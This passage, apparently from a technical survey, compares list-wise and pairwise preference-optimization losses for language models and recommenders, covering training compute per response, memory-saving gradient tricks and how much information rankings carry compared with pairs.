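Sampling new, harder negatives each epoch according to the current model's scores further improved Mult-DPO on Goodreads. Zhu and colleagues expected this because harder negatives tighten their bound, but such negatives also provide more training signal under many other losses. The researchers compared the approximate and exact losses only on examples with at most three winners. There were too few of these examples to train a useful recommender, so it remains unknown whether the exact loss would produce better recommendations.

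When users give ratings, a multi-level version of Mult-DPO applies the loss to each group of equally rated items, with all lower-rated items as negatives. On MovieLens with the 0.5B model, this raised the score from 0.0650 to 0.0732. The order between groups is informative here, and the method doesn't require an order within each group.

### Training on the top of the ranking

A judge may rank the best few items carefully and the rest with little care. For this reason, and because users of search and recommendation systems rarely look far down a list, Cai, Gao and colleagues train only on the top of the list in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025). Under Plackett-Luce, training on the top m items keeps only the first m terms of the full-ranking loss, as in RCPO.

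For eight items and m = 3, the starting pushes are +0.88, +0.73 and +0.57 for the top three and −0.43 for each of the others. The full-ranking loss would give the last item a push of −1.72. A mistake in the order of the bottom five does not affect the top-3 loss, but wrongly placing an item in the top three still harms training.

The right depth depends on the prompt. One search may have a single good result and another may have ten, so Cai and colleagues choose the depth m separately for each example. They also order the training examples in a curriculum to make learning more efficient. They report that the method learns from fewer examples and tolerates noise. It should tolerate noise best in the lower ranks, since the loss never uses their order.

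## What an extra response costs and what it can teach

Training on only the top ranks reduces the judging somewhat, but a model still has to generate every response in the list, and the policy still has to process the ones it trains on. An extra response is worthwhile only if it improves training more than spending the same money or computing time on another prompt would.

### The cost of each response

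A response can require four steps. A model writes it, a judge ranks or scores it, the reference policy computes its probability, and the policy in training computes its probability and a gradient. Recommendation methods that use random titles as rejected responses skip the first two steps. Methods without a reference policy, such as NAPO, skip the third. Because the reference policy is frozen, other methods can compute its probabilities once and store them for later epochs.

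This rough count uses one forward pass, a single run of the policy over one response, as its unit. Computing the gradient takes about two more units, so training on a response takes about three. The reference policy adds one unit, and a reward model of the same size adds another. Generating the response also takes about one unit of arithmetic, but it is slower in practice because the model produces one token at a time. The table applies this count to one prompt and one epoch. In the last two rows, the code processes both responses in every pair, even if it has already processed one of them in another pair.

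| Training data from one prompt | Responses written and scored | Responses processed in training | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair from two responses | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Best and worst of five | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| One list of five | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Winner against each of four, as separate pairs | 5 | 8 | 42 |
| Seven pairs from the top two ranks, processed separately | 5 | 14 | 66 |

Tang and Feng's training times on a server with seven H100 processors fit this count. A run took 1.5 hours with single pairs, 3.5 hours with lists of five and 11.5 hours with the seven separate pairs. Compared with single pairs, lists of five took 2.3 times as long for 2.5 times as many responses, and the seven pairs took 7.7 times as long for 7 times as many. Lists of three apparently took 2.3 hours, so the increase of about 50% is from three responses to five, not from two to five. The number of ranks in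 the loss and the choice between the MNL and Mallows-RMJ models did not noticeably affect the time.

These hours don't include generating and scoring the responses. This doesn't affect the comparison, because Tang and Feng took DPO's pair from the same five scored responses. A team that already has five scored responses per prompt would need only the two extra hours of training. A team without any responses could generate and score just two per prompt, which is much less work, but it would lose the strong contrast between the best and worst of five.

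### Why S-DPO looks cheaper than pairs

Chen and colleagues claim that S-DPO needs less computation than training on separate pairs that match the preferred response with each rejected one. With N rejected responses, they count 2N response evaluations for the pairs and N + 1 for S-DPO. S-DPO therefore needs 4 evaluations instead of 6 with three rejected responses, and 16 instead of 30 with fifteen. The saving approaches one half as N grows.

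The count is right for code that handles each pair separately, because such code runs the model on the winner N times. But the summed pairwise loss contains only N + 1 different implicit rewards, so code can compute each one once and reuse the winner's in all N terms. All-pairs training saves even more, since the six pairs from four responses take twelve evaluations when handled separately and four when each reward is computed once. The saving comes from keeping a prompt's responses together in one batch, not from the softmax.

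With either kind of loss, the prompt can also be processed once for all its responses. In the usual language models, the internal values for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the prompt's values are the same whichever response follows. Suppose a recommendation prompt has 300 tokens and each title has six. Processing 16 titles separately, each with its own copy of the prompt, takes 4,896 tokens, but processing the prompt once and then all the titles takes 396. Each extra negative then adds only six tokens. The saving is smaller in chat, where the responses are long. With a prompt of 100 tokens and five answers of 300 tokens each, sharing the prompt reduces the total from 2,000 to 1,600.

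### Overfitting on separate pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team chose long lists to collect comparisons faster, because a ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs and the labeller reads each response only once.

At first, the team shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass over it. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and each response in a list of K can appear in K − 1 separate updates per epoch. With nine responses, the model can train on each one eight times in a single pass.

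The team fixed this by keeping the pairwise loss but treating all the comparisons from a prompt as one batch element. The model processes each response once, and the loss is the average over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. With this change, the model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy and log loss on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

This was a six-billion-parameter reward model, but the same problem probably explains much of the poor result for all-pairs DPO in RCPO. Tang and Feng write that splitting rankings into pairs greatly inflated their dataset, and the 11.5-hour run is consistent with processing seven pairs per prompt separately. With InstructGPT's batching, the same seven pairs would have needed only five response evaluations, the run would have taken about 3.5 hours, and the comparison with the list losses would have been much fairer.

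### Fitting a long list into memory

Longer lists need more memory during training. To compute a gradient, a training program normally stores the intermediate values from every layer of the model until it has the loss. A list loss depends on all K responses, so the program stores these values for all of them at once. Tang and Feng write that larger lists take longer to train on because this memory use reduces the number of lists that fit into a batch.

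A program can avoid the problem because the responses interact only through their implicit rewards, which are single numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad c_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat r(x,y_i)}$$

The program first computes all K log-probabilities without storing the intermediate values, then computes the coefficients c_i from the K implicit rewards. Next, it runs each response through the model again, this time storing the intermediate values, and adds βc_i times that response's gradient to a running total. It updates the model only after the last response.

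The coefficients are the pushes calculated earlier for each loss, with a minus sign for responses that the loss raises. S-DPO and winner-against-each training therefore use the same N + 1 gradients and differ only in the numbers that multiply them. Memory use no longer grows with the length of the list, but the method requires a second forward pass, which raises the training compute per response from three units to four. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as processing the whole list at once, as long as the model behaves identically in both passes. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, must therefore switch off the same parts each time.

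S-DPO can reduce the computation further. The downward part of its gradient is an average of the negatives' gradients, weighted by their shares s_i. If the program draws one negative with probability s_i and computes gradients only for that negative and the winner, the gradient is still correct on average. With 15 negatives, this takes 16 forward passes and two full training passes, or 22 units instead of 64. This is a correct use of importance sampling, unlike MISP-DPO's fixed choice of images. But each update is noisier, so training may need more steps.

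### How much a label can teach

A simple way to compare labels is to count their possible outcomes. If all the responses are equally good, a comparison of two has two equally likely outcomes, which is one bit of information. Picking one of four has four outcomes, or two bits, and a full ranking of four has 24, or log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits. The ranking settles six pairwise comparisons, but it has fewer than six bits because their results depend on each other. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Six separate comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, and only 24 of them are consistent with a ranking.

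The number of bits in a label is only an upper limit on what a model can learn from it. A choice between two equally good answers has a full bit of uncertainty, but its outcome is random. Training depends on how precisely the rewards can be estimated from many such labels together.

Zhu and colleagues give a bound on this precision in their 2023 paper on pairwise and K-wise comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the reward parameters θ satisfies

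$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^\star\rVert_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of lists, d is the number of features in the linear reward, and C is a constant. The matrix Σ averages the feature differences over all pairs in the lists, so errors count only in directions where the compared responses differ. The bound does not directly show how much a longer list helps, because the list length K appears only in the definition of Σ and perhaps in C.

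A short calculation fills the gap under stronger assumptions: the labels follow Plackett-Luce, the reward is linear, the features of the responses vary independently and the rewards are nearly equal. The precision gained from one label, called its Fisher information, is then proportional to the sum of the squared pushes at equal rewards. For a pair, the pushes are +0.5 and −0.5, which gives a sum of 0.5. For a full ranking of four, they are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, which gives 1.92. A ranking of four therefore provides as much information as 3.8 independent pairs. Since errors shrink with the square root of the information, n such rankings give about half the error of n pairs.

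A loss that uses a ranking in another way captures only a fraction of this information, equal to the squared cosine similarity between its pushes and those of the full-ranking loss. The table gives each method's information per list as an equivalent number of independent pairs.

| Method | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 softmax or winner-against-each | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
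| One pair (best and worst) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| All-pairs training | 1.0 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 21.2 |
| Full-ranking loss | 1.0 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 25.2 |

The first row follows the formula 2N/(N + 1) for N negatives, so marking only the winner is never worth more than two pairs, however long the list. Going from three negatives to fifteen raises the information by a quarter but makes the policy process four times as many responses. The top-1 softmax and winner-against-each training share a row because their gradients point in the same direction when the rewards are equal. This fits the S-DPO recommendation experiments, where the softmax improved little on training with three separate pairs.

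The second row shows that a single pair, made up of the best and worst responses, captures 88% of the information in a ranking of four. The judge had to look at all four to find them, so the pair is much more reliable than a comparison of two random responses. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for this selection, so it overstates the reward differences by a factor of 1.8 for lists of four, but a different β can correct the scale. Best-and-worst pairs are a strong baseline because, under these assumptions, they capture more than twice as much information as S-DPO does from the same ranked list.

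Zhu and colleagues proved that the full-ranking loss has an advantage over the all-pairs loss, and the last two rows show how large it is. For lists of four to nine responses, as in InstructGPT, the full-ranking loss extracts 6% to 14% more information, so the all-pairs method would need 6% to 14% more rankings to match it. A difference that small is easy to miss in an experiment, which may be another reason the two losses nearly tied in LiPO.

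Real labels meet the assumptions of this calculation only roughly. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same odds, this would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.6, at which a comparison gives 55% as much information as one between equally good responses. Gaps of that size would change the ratios in the table somewhat. Reward models fit the assumptions less well, because they give the same ranking every time. Their errors are systematic, so extra labels from the same model don't average them out.

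### Longer lists or more prompts

Suppose a team can write and score 128,000 responses. It could collect two responses for each of 64,000 prompts, about the size of UltraFeedback, which gives 64,000 pairs. It could instead collect four responses for each of 32,000 prompts. By the calculation above, that is equivalent to 48,000 pairs if the judge marks only the winner and about 123,000 if the judge ranks all four reliably. For a fixed number of responses, longer lists are therefore better than pairs when the judge ranks every response reliably, but not when it only picks the best.

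Recommendation is different because a team usually can't buy more user histories, but random negatives are free to sample and only require extra computation during training. That computation may be worthwhile even if more negatives add only a little information.

With human labellers, the comparison also depends on how long they spend reading and judging. Finding the best of four responses takes three comparisons, and sorting all four takes up to five. Five comparisons on five fresh prompts would give five independent pairs, while the ranking is equivalent to 3.8, but the labeller would have to read ten responses instead of four. Rankings are therefore more efficient when answers are long, because most of the labeller's time goes on reading. Fresh pairs may be better when answers are short but hard to judge.

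If computing time is the limit, best-and-worst pairs look most efficient. In the units of the first table, the best and worst of five responses are worth 4.3 independent pairs and take 18 units of computing time. The full-ranking loss on the same five responses is worth 5.4 pairs and takes 30 units, while S-DPO is worth 1.6 pairs and also takes 30. An ordinary pair from two responses takes 12 units.

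These estimates ignore the variety of prompts. Halving the number of prompts may remove whole subjects or kinds of request from the training data, and extra answers to the remaining prompts would not replace them. Answers from one model to the same prompt also tend to be similar, so the features of a fifth answer may add little to those of the first four.

There is little direct evidence on this choice. Tang and Feng report that Mallows-RMJ, a list method, using the top two of five responses, matched DPO on AlpacaEval with about 40% of the training data. Mallows-RMJ takes 3.5 hours to train on the full dataset, so 40% would take about 1.4 hours, close to DPO's 1.5. With fewer prompts, it would also have needed only about 40% as many written and scored responses, since DPO's pairs also came from lists of five.

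But the comparison changes both the loss and the list. On the complete dataset, Mallows-RMJ with one pair per prompt had a much higher raw win rate than DPO, so it might also have matched DPO with fewer prompts. The result also seems to come from checkpoints within one long run. A separate run on 40% of the prompts, with its own learning-rate schedule, could end up better or worse than the checkpoint.

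The results in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* conflict with the calculation. On Mistral 7B, training on whole lists clearly beat training on only the best and worst responses, and training on the winner against each other response did well, although it should extract the least information. A reward model supplied the rankings, so the labels had little of the random noise that the calculation assumes. With such labels, extra responses may help mainly by giving the model a training signal on a wider range of text, which Fisher information under Plackett-Luce does not measure.
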